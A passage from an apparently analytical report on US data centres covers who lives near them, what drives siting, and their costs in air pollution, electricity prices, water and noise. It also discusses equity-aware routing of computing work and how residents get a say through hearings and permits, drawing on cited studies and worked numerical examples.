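Those announced projects are also the least likely to be built. If companies built everything they have announced, US data centres would use 2,086 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than three times what the consultancy McKinsey projects. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues treat their figure as an upper bound and assume that the sites that get built will resemble those announced. That's a reasonable default, but it would be wrong if some communities are better than others at stopping projects.

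### Less white, but not poorer

Data centres do not cluster in poor areas the way people expect landfills to. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found higher median incomes in tracts with data centres in every period, although they had expected the opposite because economic theory predicts that unpleasant facilities will be in poor areas. Hampton and Nost found no general excess of low-income residents within a mile of data centres. In the county model by Ancona and colleagues, a one-standard-deviation increase in poverty is associated with about 9 percent fewer data centres.

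Data centres probably tend to be in richer places because they are built in suburbs. Across US census tracts, income peaks at roughly 500 people per square kilometre and is lower in both denser and sparser tracts. The centres that opened in 2024 and 2025 are in tracts close to that density, with a median income about $27,000 higher than in other tracts. Planned centres are in sparser tracts, where the gap shrinks to about $6,000, and it disappears by 2029. If companies keep building farther out, the finding that data centres are less common in poorer places may no longer hold.

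The averages also combine very different neighbourhoods. Tracts that received a data centre between 2010 and 2023 had higher incomes than other tracts but the same poverty rate. Both figures varied more among the tracts with new centres, as they would if the group included both rich suburbs and poor inner-city districts, in which case the average would not describe either.

The Multiracial Democracy Project found that the racial disparities persisted after it controlled for population, household income, education, land costs, distance to major transmission lines, and state. Less white tracts tend to be poorer, and data centres tend to go to richer tracts, so controlling for income may widen the racial gap. In the landfill studies, by contrast, a sceptic could argue that such controls should make the gap disappear. Gault gives only one set of odds and does not say whether it comes from before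 or after the controls, which could make a large difference.

### Other sources of the disagreement

Studies also differ in their comparison group. If a state is 80 percent white and its data centres stand in tracts that are 65 percent white, those tracts are whiter than the country as a whole (58 percent) but less white than the state. A national comparison, like the one Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues made, would show no excess of non-white residents near the data centres, while a same-state comparison would show one. In a state with few white residents, a national comparison can wrongly show an excess.

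Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues record only the share of residents who are non-Hispanic white, a measure that does not distinguish a prosperous, mostly Asian suburb from a poor, mostly Black district. The highest odds in the Multiracial Democracy Project analysis were for majority-Asian tracts. Readers who take "communities of colour" to mean only places like the Houston neighbourhood with the landfills will therefore misjudge where many data centres are.

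Who lives near a data centre depends partly on its size. Hyperscale data centres are very large facilities that companies such as Meta and Google build for their own computing. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, counted 403 of them, with an average power capacity of at least 40 megawatts, and estimated that they use at least 2.1 percent of the country's electricity. Co-location centres, which hold computers for many customers, are usually much smaller. They are often also junctions in the communications network, which is a reason to build them in cities. The Multiracial Democracy Project looked at the two types separately and found that hyperscale centres are typically not in communities of colour. Most of the hyperscale centres that promise large economic benefits are in white rural areas.

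The racial disparity seems to come mainly from the smaller urban centres. Counting every centre equally gives a 2-megawatt building the same weight as a 200-megawatt campus. Weighting the centres by power might shrink or reverse the disparity, but also weighting them by the number of people nearby would raise it again, because a small centre in a dense city has far more neighbours. Hampton and Nost weighted their air pollution figures by population, and the exposure they found was largely in big cities.

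The benefits are also uneven. Meta is building a $50 billion hyperscale centre in rural Louisiana. According to Gault, community leaders there expect 1,000 permanent jobs and say sales tax revenue has risen by 2,000 percent. A city neighbourhood with a co-location centre is less likely to be offered similar benefits.

Most of these studies compare tracts that host data centres with tracts that don't. Mohai and Saha found that this method understated racial gaps around hazardous waste sites. Both of the largest studies use it, so it can't explain why they disagree, but both may be missing disparities close to the data centres. In Taylor, Texas, a white family gave the city land for a park. Gault reports that the city never built the park, and that a data centre is now due to go there, next to a Black neighbourhood. If the surrounding tract is mostly white, a tract-level study would record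 the data centre as being in a white area. Rural tracts cover a lot of ground, so this problem will grow as developers move out of the cities.

The Consumer Federation of America (2025) notes that California, Texas and Illinois have clusters of data centres in places with high environmental burdens, while Virginia has fewer in such communities. Virginia has more data centres than any other state, so its suburbs heavily influence a national average.

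This evidence doesn't show whether the data centres or their neighbours came first. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues describe every tract by the 2020 census, so they match a centre that opened in 2012 with the people living nearby eight years later. In 2022, officials in Augusta, Georgia, authorised a $2 billion centre near a new housing development. Two-thirds of the people who have moved into the development since are Black, according to Mahoney. A later map will show a data centre beside a Black community, although many of its residents arrived after officials approved the centre. Finding out how common this is would require before-and-after comparisons like those Mohai and Saha made for hazardous waste.

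Nobody has yet compared the two largest studies using the same list of centres, opening dates and controls, so it is unclear how much of the gap between their results would close. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues used a commercial dataset that outsiders cannot simply download. There is also no good explanation for why the odds are so much higher for majority-Asian tracts. Proximity to technology jobs could be a reason, but that is a guess.

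### What developers look for

Data centre developers need a lot of electricity, fast fibre-optic connections, suitable land and reasonable tax terms. Ancona and colleagues tested which of these factors are associated with more data centres in 910 US cities, defined as metropolitan areas and smaller towns with their surrounding counties. Their model estimates how much the expected number of centres changes when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

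Of the factors measured, the generating capacity of local power plants has the strongest link to the number of data centres in a city. A city one standard deviation higher on capacity has about 3.8 times as many data centres, compared with about 2.1 times for employment in information technology and 1.6 times for broadband quality. State tax incentives add only about 13 percent. Frequent natural hazards reduce the number by over a third. Water stress has no detectable effect, so companies do not seem to avoid dry places.

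When Ancona and colleagues repeated the analysis by county, the order changed, with broadband ranked first and power second, and the link with tax incentives disappeared. Land prices, which they added at this level, made no measurable difference. This counts against the common explanation that companies go where land is cheap, but does not rule it out. The price estimates rest on a model calibrated to 2010, prices vary a lot within a county, and many data centres occupy leased or converted buildings.

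Old coal plants are a smaller but growing attraction for data centres. When one closes, its high-voltage lines and grid connection remain, and a new connection is slow and expensive to get. Areas that the federal government classes as hurt by coal closures hold 3.0 percent of operating data centres (90) and 6.5 percent of those under development (79). The counts are small, but the share has doubled. *Inside the Urban Machine*, NYU Tandon's summary of its researchers' study, reports the doubling for all "energy communities", a wider federal category. But in the counts of individual centres, that category's share rises only from 25 to 31 percent.

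Criteria like these can produce unequal siting even if no one considers who lives where. Suppose high-voltage lines cross 30 percent of a state's majority-Black tracts and 15 percent of its white ones. A developer who picks at random among the tracts with a line is twice as likely to choose any given majority-Black tract as any given white one. The Multiracial Democracy Project argues that something similar has happened. Redlining, the practice of denying loans and other opportunities to Americans of colour, confined many of them to particular neighbourhoods, and transmission lines often ran through the Black neighbourhoods. Dhanaraj Thakur, a co-author, told Gault that he doubted developers were seeking out communities of colour.

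Proximity to major transmission lines is a plausible mechanism, but it cannot explain the whole disparity, which persisted after the Multiracial Democracy Project controlled for distance to those lines. Fibre routes, industrial zoning and older telecommunications buildings might explain the rest. They may reflect the same history, but the project's listed controls do not include them.

Tax policy could steer data centres more directly towards poor areas. Opportunity Zones are low-income tracts where investors get federal tax relief, and the government is drawing up a new set. NCRC's *Mapping Hyperscale Harm*, a map from a coalition that campaigns for fair lending and investment, rates the eligible rural tracts by how well their power grid and internet connections would suit an AI data centre. It shows where companies could combine good infrastructure with a tax break, though the weak results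 for state incentives make it uncertain that they will.

### The move to rural areas

Planned construction will put more rural communities in the United States near data centres. In *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, Seets and Radde (2026) found that 87 percent of operating centres are in urban areas, while 67 percent of planned ones are in rural areas. Three-quarters of the planned centres are in the South and Midwest, and 39 percent of them are in counties that have no data centres today.

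NYU Tandon says its researchers' work challenges the idea that data centres are rural, because 97.5 percent of the 4,283 centres are in metropolitan or smaller "micropolitan" areas. The conflict with Pew comes mostly from definitions, since those areas consist of whole counties, including farmland. Under the Census Bureau's stricter definition of an urban area, the share falls to 73.5 percent. Ancona and colleagues also combined operating centres with ones under development. Applying Pew's percentages to that mixture gives about 71 percent urban, so the two analyses, which use the same industry database, nearly agree.

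Rural sites have fewer people around them. 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of an operating data centre. Planned centres will increase the total by about half but bring only another 4 percent of the population within that distance. Judged only by the number of people exposed, the move to rural sites looks like an improvement.

But the centres are getting much bigger. Those that opened between 2010 and 2023 had an average capacity of 21 megawatts, and those opening between 2024 and 2030 average about 100. Fewer people will live near them, but each may have more to put up with. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues also suspect that small places are worse at negotiating, because they have fewer planners and lawyers and less experience of large companies. They did not test this, but it fits this report's idea of power, because a white rural county with average incomes may have no practical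 way to refuse a company worth more than its state's annual budget, or to get good terms from it.

### How much location matters for total pollution

If location decides who the neighbours are, governments might hope that better locations would also reduce the total damage. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues tested this by splitting the projected growth in pollution into two parts. Scale is the part that comes from using more electricity. Composition, the part that comes from location, arises when data centres move to regions with cleaner or dirtier power. In simplified form:

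Change in pollution = (average pollution per unit of electricity × growth in electricity use) + (average electricity use × change in pollution per unit)

Each average is the midpoint between the values at the start and end of the period. Suppose data centres use 100 units of electricity and cause 0.50 tons of carbon dioxide per unit, then later use 400 units at 0.52 tons per unit. Emissions rise by 158 tons, from 50 to 208. The scale part is 0.51 × 300 = 153 tons, or 97 percent of the increase, and the location part is 250 × 0.02 = 5 tons.

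Scale accounts for about 97 percent of the projected growth in carbon emissions from 2024 to 2030, and 97.5 percent of the growth in damage from local air pollution. Between 2010 and 2025, changes in location left carbon emissions about 4 percent lower, and local pollution damage about 12 percent lower, than if data centres had kept their 2010 distribution. The calculation assumes that power grids stay as they were in 2023, which is a strong assumption when data centres are causing companies to build new power plants.

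Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues conclude that policies encouraging data centres to choose better locations would do little to reduce total damage. Their breakdown does not quite prove that, because it measures only the moves that companies have announced, which make little difference to how clean the power is. A government could require moves that make a larger difference. In the 13 grid regions they used, local air pollution costs range from about $4 to $17 per megawatt-hour, so moving a centre from the dirtiest region to the cleanest would cut that damage by more than three-quarters. The range for carbon is narrower, from 0.41 to 0.67 tons per megawatt-hour.

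Even so, the conclusion is probably right for carbon. If companies built everything they have announced, emissions from data centres would rise 61-fold by 2030. Halving the emissions per unit of electricity would still leave a thirtyfold rise, and building in the cleanest of these regions would not halve them. Only slower growth, more efficient computing or much cleaner electricity could substantially limit the total.

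These percentages greatly understate how much location matters to people nearby, because they add up damage across the country. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues point out that the breakdown does not show which communities suffer that damage. Much of the air pollution comes from power plants that may be far from the data centre, so moving the data centre may not help the people who live beside the plants. Noise and exhaust from backup generators affect whoever lives near the data centre, wherever it is built. Siting rules therefore mainly change who bears the local burden, and whoever writes them has to decide where the centres should go instead.

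The Multiracial Democracy Project recommends special zoning for data centres and a racial impact statement before construction. Such statements might have led to questions about many of the urban centres built before 2024. They would lead to fewer questions about the rural centres planned for the end of the decade, which will be several times larger but in areas where most residents are white.

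## What data centres cost their neighbours in air, water, noise and bills

Many of the people a data centre harms do not live nearby, because polluted air crosses state lines and higher electricity rates can reach every customer of the same utility.

### Air pollution

Most of the air pollution data centres cause comes from the distant power plants that supply them. Many data centres also keep diesel generators for power cuts and run them regularly as a test. Some companies burn gas on site to avoid waiting years for a grid connection, as xAI has done in Memphis.

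All of these release nitrogen oxides and fine particles (PM2.5, less than 2.5 micrometres across), and coal plants also release sulphur dioxide. Some of the gas turns into more fine particles in the air. Fine particles cause asthma, heart disease and early death. The EPA treats them as harmful at any concentration, so a power plant can meet the legal limits and still make people ill.

A doctor cannot trace an asthma attack to a data centre, so researchers estimate the damage with models. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first known as *The Unpaid Toll*, uses COBRA, the EPA's screening model. The paper works out what share of the electricity in each of 14 grid regions goes to data centres, assigns them the same share of the pollution from that region's power plants, and adds an estimate for backup generators. COBRA then calculates how far the pollution drifts, how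 much it raises concentrations in each county, how many more people fall ill or die, and what that costs in dollars.

Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, used a different model, AP4, but the step from particles to deaths has the same form:

Extra deaths = population × usual death rate × (1 − e^(−β × added PM2.5))

Here β is how strongly deaths rise with pollution. COBRA uses a low value of 0.00639 and a high one of 0.01133. Suppose data centres add 0.05 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre to the air of a county with a million people, 1 percent of whom die in a normal year. The formula gives between 3.2 and 5.7 extra deaths a year. At $10 million per death, the value Muller takes from the EPA, the damage is $32 million to $57 million a year. The value per death is the same for rich and poor people. The formula includes the usual death rate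 because the same pollution kills more people where more are old or sick.

Han and colleagues estimate that US data centres caused $6.7 billion in health damage in 2023, including about 430 deaths. They project $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion for 2028, and the higher figure includes about 1,300 deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. Power plants caused 92 percent of the 2023 damage. The total is only 1.3 percent of the health damage from all the fuel that US power plants, factories and buildings burn.

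However, the damage is very uneven. The average household's share in 2023 was $47. The share in the worst-affected county was about seven times the average and about 200 times that in the least-affected county. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia. The burden also tends to be heaviest where other fuel burning already does the most harm (the correlation across counties is 0.84), so it adds to existing disadvantage. COBRA gives results only for whole counties, so it cannot be used to tell whether poor neighbourhoods within them fare worse. Its emissions data are also based on the regulations of May 2018.

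Exhaust from backup generators also spreads beyond the data centres' own counties. Data centres in Virginia have permits to emit about 13,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from their generators, but in 2023 they emitted about 7 percent of that. Assuming emissions at 10 percent of the permitted level, Han and colleagues estimate 13 to 19 deaths a year and $220 million to $300 million in damage. Loudoun County has the most data centres, but the damage there is about $30 per household, compared with $47 in Montgomery County, Maryland, and $100 in Fairfax City. A long regional power cut could raise emissions to the permitted limit and increase the damage tenfold.

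Muller's headline figure is much larger, at $24.6 billion for about 2,800 data centres in 2025. But $20 billion of it is climate damage, which falls on the whole world and mostly on future generations. The other $4.6 billion comes from local air pollution, and is the better measure of harm to people downwind. The climate part also depends heavily on the assumed cost of a ton of carbon dioxide. If that is $50 instead of $190, the total drops to $9.9 billion.

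That is less than Han and colleagues' figure, although data centres used over 40 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2023. Han and colleagues estimate that power plants cause about $35 of health damage per megawatt-hour, while Muller estimates about $18. Muller counts only deaths and uses newer emissions data for most of the main pollutants, which probably explains part of the gap. Both estimates put the total damage at billions of dollars a year, but they differ too much to settle a dispute over a particular site.

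In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped estimating how much limits on air pollution save in health costs, and it will count only the costs to industry, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities* (2026).

### Electricity bills

Data centres can raise electricity prices for everyone. Grid operators use the cheapest power plants first, so extra demand brings in more expensive ones and raises the wholesale price. *Processing Power*, a Dallas Fed working paper, simulated this hour by hour and found that data centres had already raised US wholesale prices by 3 to 5 percent on average, and by much more near the big clusters. If companies build the data centres they have proposed and use them heavily, wholesale prices could rise by about 50 percent by 2028. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage,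 because they also cover wires, maintenance and other costs.

Costs can also reach neighbours through the grid. When a utility builds a power line or substation for a data centre, state regulators usually let it recover the cost, plus a profit, from its customers. They also decide how to divide the cost among households, businesses and large industrial users. Fortune (2026) notes that the rules vary by state and locality.

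An invented example shows why higher electricity bills matter most to poor households. A utility needs another $100 million a year to pay for upgrades, and regulators assign 40 percent of it to 500,000 households. Each household pays $80 more a year, which is 0.4 percent of a $20,000 income but only 0.04 percent of a $200,000 income. Poor households may use somewhat less electricity than rich ones, but they use far more than a tenth as much, and they have less room to cut back on other things.

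Supporters of data centres rightly point out that a large new customer can also make electricity cheaper. Suppose a utility has $1 billion in fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents of fixed cost per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 billion. The fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 9.2 cents if serving the data centre adds $100 million to fixed costs, but rises to 10.8 cents if it adds $300 million. The outcome depends on whether the data centre pays at least what it costs to serve, which regulators can require. Other customers still carry a risk, because the utility builds first and may still have those costs to cover if the data centre closes early or never opens.

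Forecasts and research differ on how data centres affect electricity prices. Goldman Sachs expects the AI build-out to raise electricity costs by 6 percent between 2026 and 2027 and a further 3 percent by 2028. An article in Fortune (2026) contrasts this forecast with a working paper from the Electric Power Research Institute, a utility research body, that complicates the supposed link between data centres and higher prices.

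*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) provides the best local evidence, covering US counties from 1995 to 2020. Companies choose places with cheap power, so simply comparing counties with and without data centres would be misleading. The researchers instead predicted each county's data centre growth from older features, such as its distance from a long-haul fibre connection, combined with the industry's growth abroad. Counties with more predicted growth had higher electricity prices in every period.

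When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only within the same state, however, the effect on electricity prices fell by about nine-tenths and could have been chance. This weakens the finding but doesn't refute it, because a utility may spread its costs over many counties. People far from a data centre would then pay as much as people next to it, and comparing their counties would show no effect. In a revised version of the paper with different predictors, Alvarez and colleagues still find higher electricity prices, but only some years after the data centres' growth.

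### Water

Water is hard to move over long distances, so a data centre's effect on a town's supply depends on how much water the local system can spare. The industry's defenders emphasise that data centres use a small share of water, and nationally they are right. Data centres take only about 0.3 percent of the US public water supply, according to the University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*.

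Much of the strain on water systems comes on the hottest days, because many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water and need far more of it in a heatwave. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, found that a data centre's water use on its peak day is often six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. Utilities have to build pipes and treatment plants for that peak, so a site that averages half a million gallons a day could need 3 million gallons of daily capacity. The last national survey, from 2006, found that systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average of 0.84 million gallons a day to spare. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of the water authority said, "We just don't have the water".

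Data centres evaporate about 75 percent of the water they take, compared with about 12 percent for other users of public water. According to the National Wildlife Federation's *Data Centers, Water, and the Strain on Local Resources* (2026), one Google data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, used more than a billion gallons in 2024, about as much as 13,300 people use in a year. It drew this water from the Missouri River, which also supplies the town.

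Companies sometimes pay for the extra water capacity. One has committed up to $400 million to water systems in Louisiana, and a developer in Wisconsin is paying over $100 million for upgrades prompted by a request for 1.2 million gallons a day. But money doesn't always solve the problem. According to a Virginia county's own records, expanding one project's supply from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day would limit the water available to other places and hold back their development. Those places would lose future homes and businesses, a loss that wouldn't appear on water bills.

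*The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the problem is manageable but concedes that no accurate national data exist on how much water data centres consume. The claim is technically sound, since operators can cool with air and use almost no water. But Han and colleagues cite company figures showing that water-cooled data centres use 25 to 35 percent less electricity, with the biggest savings when the grid is under most strain. Dry cooling therefore saves the town's water but adds to electricity bills and to pollution near power plants. It may not save much water overall, because power plants use water too. Guidi and Dominici estimate that 472 large US data centres account for about 300 billion litres a year, roughly three-quarters of it at the power plants that supply them (Salata Institute, *Study maps water footprint of AI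 data centers*, 2026).

The best figure for a single site outside the United States comes from Santiago, Chile, where Google's data centre used 397 million litres of drinking water in 2023, Nearshore Americas reports, citing the company's annual report. That is about a tenth of the Council Bluffs figure, but Santiago is much drier. After residents and local authorities filed a complaint against a second Google data centre in Chile in 2020, the company committed to other cooling methods, Context reports.

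In the semi-desert Mexican state of Querétaro, the evidence is much poorer and the hardship is greater. *Resistance blooms in Mexico's data centre valley* (Baptista and McDonnell, 2026) describes strict water rationing and power cuts in the town of Viborillas, which residents partly blame on nearby data centres. The state had recently had its worst drought in a century, so many of these shortages might have happened anyway. According to the BBC's *Thirsty data centres boom in drought-hit Mexico*, residents have asked the authorities how much water the data centres use and have not been told. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies and the government can separate the data centres' effect from the drought's.

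### Noise

Noise is the most local burden and the least studied. Cooling fans run day and night, and generators are loud when staff test them. Sound from a compact source drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so it affects people in the closest homes, whom county or even tract averages will miss. Hicks's *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* cites a preliminary 2025 review that found higher noise levels in Northern Virginia. Mendoza's *A Review of Recent Reports on Data Centers* reports that noise was among the concerns raised in a survey of nearly 100 residents of Prince George's County, Maryland, conducted for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and a university centre. This evidence shows that people mind the noise, but it doesn't establish how many lose sleep or fall ill because of it.

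### Jobs, taxes and house prices

Local governments want data centres mainly for tax revenue and jobs. The two Northern Virginia counties with the most data centres collect about $1.2 billion a year in tax from them, according to the blogger Masley. Masley disputes Han and colleagues' estimate of the damage from generators, objecting that damage that large would cancel out about a fifth of this revenue.

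Even if the estimate is right, most of the people harmed don't get the revenue. Loudoun County bears about $5 million a year of the damage from Virginia's generators. Montgomery County, in Maryland, bears about $20 million and has no claim on Virginia's taxes. For Loudoun's residents as a group, data centres are a very good deal. Other places negotiate worse terms, and most state and local policies offer the industry tax breaks, according to Mendoza's review.

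Most of the jobs are temporary construction work. Alvarez and colleagues found that the effect on construction employment was more than eight times larger over the ten years to 2005 than over the 25 years to 2020. A running data centre needs few staff. The mayor of De Soto, Kansas, a town of 7,000, expects 150 to 200 jobs, according to Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*.

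A county's wider economy does seem to benefit from data centres. In the first version of their study, Alvarez and colleagues found that when a county's cumulative data centre revenue rose about 2.7-fold, total employment was 3.9 percent higher by 2020. Among counties in the same state, the figure was 2.6 percent and could have been due to chance. One of their predictors, the county's share of the country's college-educated urban population in 1980, was also doubtful, because places with many graduates have boomed for reasons other than data centres. They dropped it in the revised version and still found gains in employment, wages and income, which makes the result more convincing.

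Another study, by Bahar and Wright, found that private employment rose by 4 to 5 percent in the five to six years after a county got its first large data centre. That figure may be out of date, since Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* says the findings on jobs, wages and home prices have been revised. Fortune also reports that counties with several data centres gained more than those with a single isolated one, which suggests that the rural counties now getting their first may gain less.

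House prices rise as well, which makes homeowners richer but means tenants and first-time buyers pay more. In the first version of the study by Alvarez and colleagues, the same increase in data centre revenue raised a county's house price index by about 18 percentage points relative to its 1995 level. A tenant who doesn't work in construction or computing could end up with higher rent, a higher electricity bill and no direct benefit except better-funded public services. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens. The study's data end in 2020, before companies began building the very large AI sites.

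The industry's strongest argument is that AI's benefit to the whole economy could easily outweigh its pollution. Muller assumes that AI accounts for 15 percent of data centres' electricity use, and so for $3.7 billion of their damage. If AI raised US economic output by 0.5 percent, that damage would equal 2.4 percent of the gain. Even if AI caused all $24.6 billion of the data centres' damage, the damage would equal about a sixth of the gain. The winners could therefore afford to compensate everyone AI harms, but a net gain doesn't require them to. The industry's output and damage are already in different places. California has 37 percent of the output of US data processing and hosting, but its data centres cause 2 percent of the damage, while Virginia has under 3 percent of the output and its data centres cause over 17 percent of the damage.

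### Routing work away from the worst-affected region

Operators can shift computing work between data centres, and their software already sends it where electricity is cheap or clean. To protect whichever region is worst off as well, *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI* proposes that the software should minimise

Σₜ Σᵢ cost(i, t) + λ × maxᵢ [ Σₜ E(i, t) ]

In this formula, i is a data centre and t is a period of time, such as an hour. Cost(i, t) and E(i, t) depend on how much work the software sends to site i in that period. The first part adds up ordinary costs, such as energy, across all sites. E is the environmental burden on the site's region, such as water use, and "max" selects the region with the largest total. The weight λ sets how much the operator will pay to reduce that region's burden. If λ is zero, fairness has no effect on where the software sends work.

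For example, an operator might have 100 jobs to split between two sites. A job costs $1 and uses 3 litres of water at site A, and costs $2 and uses 1 litre at site B. The cheapest plan sends every job to A, which costs $100 and uses 300 litres there. With λ set at $1 per litre, the best plan sends 25 jobs to A and 75 to B. Each site then uses 75 litres, and the operator pays $175. Sending any more jobs to B would make B the worst-off site.

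Nobody knows which region will be worst off until the period is over, so the software keeps a running penalty for each site. It raises the penalty when the site's burden is high and steers later work elsewhere. In *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI via Geographical Load Balancing*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested this with separate penalties for carbon and water. They simulated ten data centres in the United States, Europe and Asia, using 18 days of records from a real language model.

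| Routing rule | Average energy cost per site | Water use at the worst site | Carbon emissions at the worst site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest electricity | $29,170 | 2,608 m³ | 205 tons |
| Lowest total carbon | $47,708 | 2,672 m³ | 167 tons |
| Nearest data centre | $47,038 | 2,091 m³ | 143 tons |
| Equity-aware | $37,643 | 1,928 m³ | 139 tons |
| Equity-aware, with perfect foresight | $36,106 | 1,705 m³ | 129 tons |

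The equity-aware rule cut water use at the worst site by 26 percent and carbon by 32 percent compared with the cheapest routing, but raised energy costs by 29 percent. *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI* reports a smaller increase of about 16 percent from a similar simulation. Compared with using the nearest data centre, a common default, the equity-aware rule was a fifth cheaper but cut water use at the worst-off sites by only 8 percent and carbon by only 3 percent. The rule that minimised total carbon led to the highest water use at any one site, so a company can cut its total carbon and still make things worse for one community.

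Carbon is a poor guide to the harm people suffer. Li and colleagues use it as a stand-in for local air pollution, but Han and colleagues found only a weak link between a unit of electricity's carbon emissions and its health damage. Across 13 of one company's sites, those with lower carbon emissions tended to do slightly more damage to health. Han and colleagues propose routing computing work by estimated health damage instead, and in their simulation this cut one company's total damage by about 26 percent while slightly lowering its energy costs. But their method minimises the total, and pollution does less total damage where few people live. It could send more work to regions whose power plants have few neighbours and leave each of those neighbours worse off. Putting health damage into the equity-aware formula would solve both problems, provided it counted damage per person.

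Routing also does not reduce demand. Li and colleagues require the software to serve every request, so if the workload grows everywhere, the burden on the worst-off region grows too. If that burden grows in proportion to the workload, growth of about 35 percent would cancel the 26 percent cut in water use. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* cites forecasts that electricity use by US data centres will grow by 13 to 27 percent a year. If the workload grew at those rates, the gain would be gone in roughly 15 to 30 months. The method also needs spare capacity in better-off regions and an operator willing to pay more than the cheapest routing costs.

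## Who gets a say before a data centre is built

With routing software, the operator decides where the burden goes. Residents can influence that decision only if they learn about a planned data centre early enough and an official is required to hear them before construction starts.

### Four decisions

A data centre in the United States usually needs zoning approval, an air permit and an electricity contract, and in many places it also gets a tax deal. The order varies, but talks about electricity and tax often begin first.

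Zoning gives residents their best chance to object. A city or county divides its land into zones and lists what owners may build in each. If the zone already allows data centres, the developer can build "by right", which means staff check the plans against the code and nobody votes. Otherwise the developer has to request a rezoning or a special exception, and officials normally hold a public hearing before voting. A paper from Duke University argues that local governments have the most leverage during planning and design, before the developer has fully committed its money, and that those with by-right rules often give it up. Chandler, Arizona, now requires a public hearing for every new data centre, according to the National League of Cities' *Data Centers Fact Sheet 3* (2025). Other places use overlays, which are extra rules for a particular area. Prince William County, Virginia, used them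 to set 24-hour noise limits, but its overlays also enabled large-scale rezoning for data centre parks.

The air permit covers the fuel-burning equipment on site, from a few backup generators to a whole power plant. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against xAI sets out the rules for large sources in areas that meet federal air standards. A plant that could emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant in a year needs a permit before construction. The applicant must use a model to show that the air will stay within federal limits, and must install the best available pollution controls. Mississippi must also make the application public and take comments. Residents can learn from the application how much pollution to expect, which they may never hear at a zoning meeting.

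The developer signs a power contract with a utility. If state regulators have to approve the contract, or the power plants and lines it requires, the public can usually comment or join the case. Most residents find this hard because the proceedings are technical and may take place far away. The local council may vote on a tax deal at a meeting anyone can attend, but there is no local vote if state law gives a tax break to every data centre above a certain size.

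### How residents lose these chances

Secrecy can deny communities a meaningful say before a data centre is built. The Berkman Klein Center's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers?* quotes researcher Ben Green's interview with The Harvard Gazette. Green describes secret contracts, heavy redactions in those that become public, and policymakers who sign nondisclosure agreements. An official who has signed one may be unable to tell constituents which company is coming or how much water it wants. Developers have an ordinary business reason for secrecy, since landowners would raise their prices if they knew who was buying. But the secrecy covers the planning stage, when local governments have the most leverage.

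Officials can also approve a project without a hearing, as they did in Augusta, Georgia, in 2022 for the $2 billion data centre known as Project Eisenhower. Zakiya Mabery, who lives a ten-minute walk from the site, told Mahoney that she heard about it only after the approval and would never have bought her house if she had known. A hearing in 2022 would have left a public record for buyers to find, though it could not have included people who had yet to move in.

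The Trump administration has ordered federal agencies to exempt data centre projects from environmental review and has pushed them to limit public comment. Federal review applies only when a federal agency funds, permits or hosts a project, so many private data centres never faced it. The change matters most on federal land, where local zoning boards have little authority. Mahoney reports in *After a white town rejected a data center* that the administration has picked a former nuclear weapons complex at Savannah River, South Carolina, as one of four flagship sites for AI data centres and energy projects.

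### Whether hearings stop data centres

Researchers at Harvard University have built a tool called Zoned Out that tracks which projects had a hearing. According to Mahoney, places that held a hearing before construction were nearly 80 percent white on average, while places that didn't were about 60 percent people of colour. Officials blocked 66 percent of the projects that had a hearing and approved 80 percent of those that did not.

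The racial gap matters whether or not hearings change outcomes, because being heard is part of procedural justice. But the outcome figures don't show that hearings cause refusals. Under by-right zoning, officials hold no hearing and can't vote to refuse a project, so the same rule leads to both the missing hearing and the approval. Organised opposition can also lead to both a hearing and a refusal. Fortune (2026) quotes a report that found opposition sometimes began with a rumour, before anyone had filed a project.

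A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose developers propose 100 data centres in places with well-organised opponents and 100 in places without. Officials block 60 percent of the projects in the organised places and 20 percent in the others, whether or not they hold a hearing. The organised places get hearings on 80 of their projects, and the others get hearings on 20. Officials then block 52 of the 100 projects that had a hearing (48 + 4) and 28 of the 100 that didn't (12 + 16). Projects with a hearing are almost twice as likely to be blocked, even though the hearings had no effect on officials' decisions.

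Officials also approve projects after hearing strong objections. In Hermantown, Minnesota, opponents of a Google data centre chanted in the council chamber for two hours in October 2026, and the council postponed its votes. Four days later it unanimously approved the measures the project needed, according to MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026). Anderson's *East side data center wins approval, despite community opposition* (2026) reports that an Indianapolis commission voted 6–1 for a campus on the city's east side, although the developer had scaled the project back. Counting only approvals and refusals would miss that kind of concession.

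A better test would compare similar projects just above and just below the size that triggers a hearing, or decisions in a city like Chandler before and after it began requiring hearings.

### Who objects

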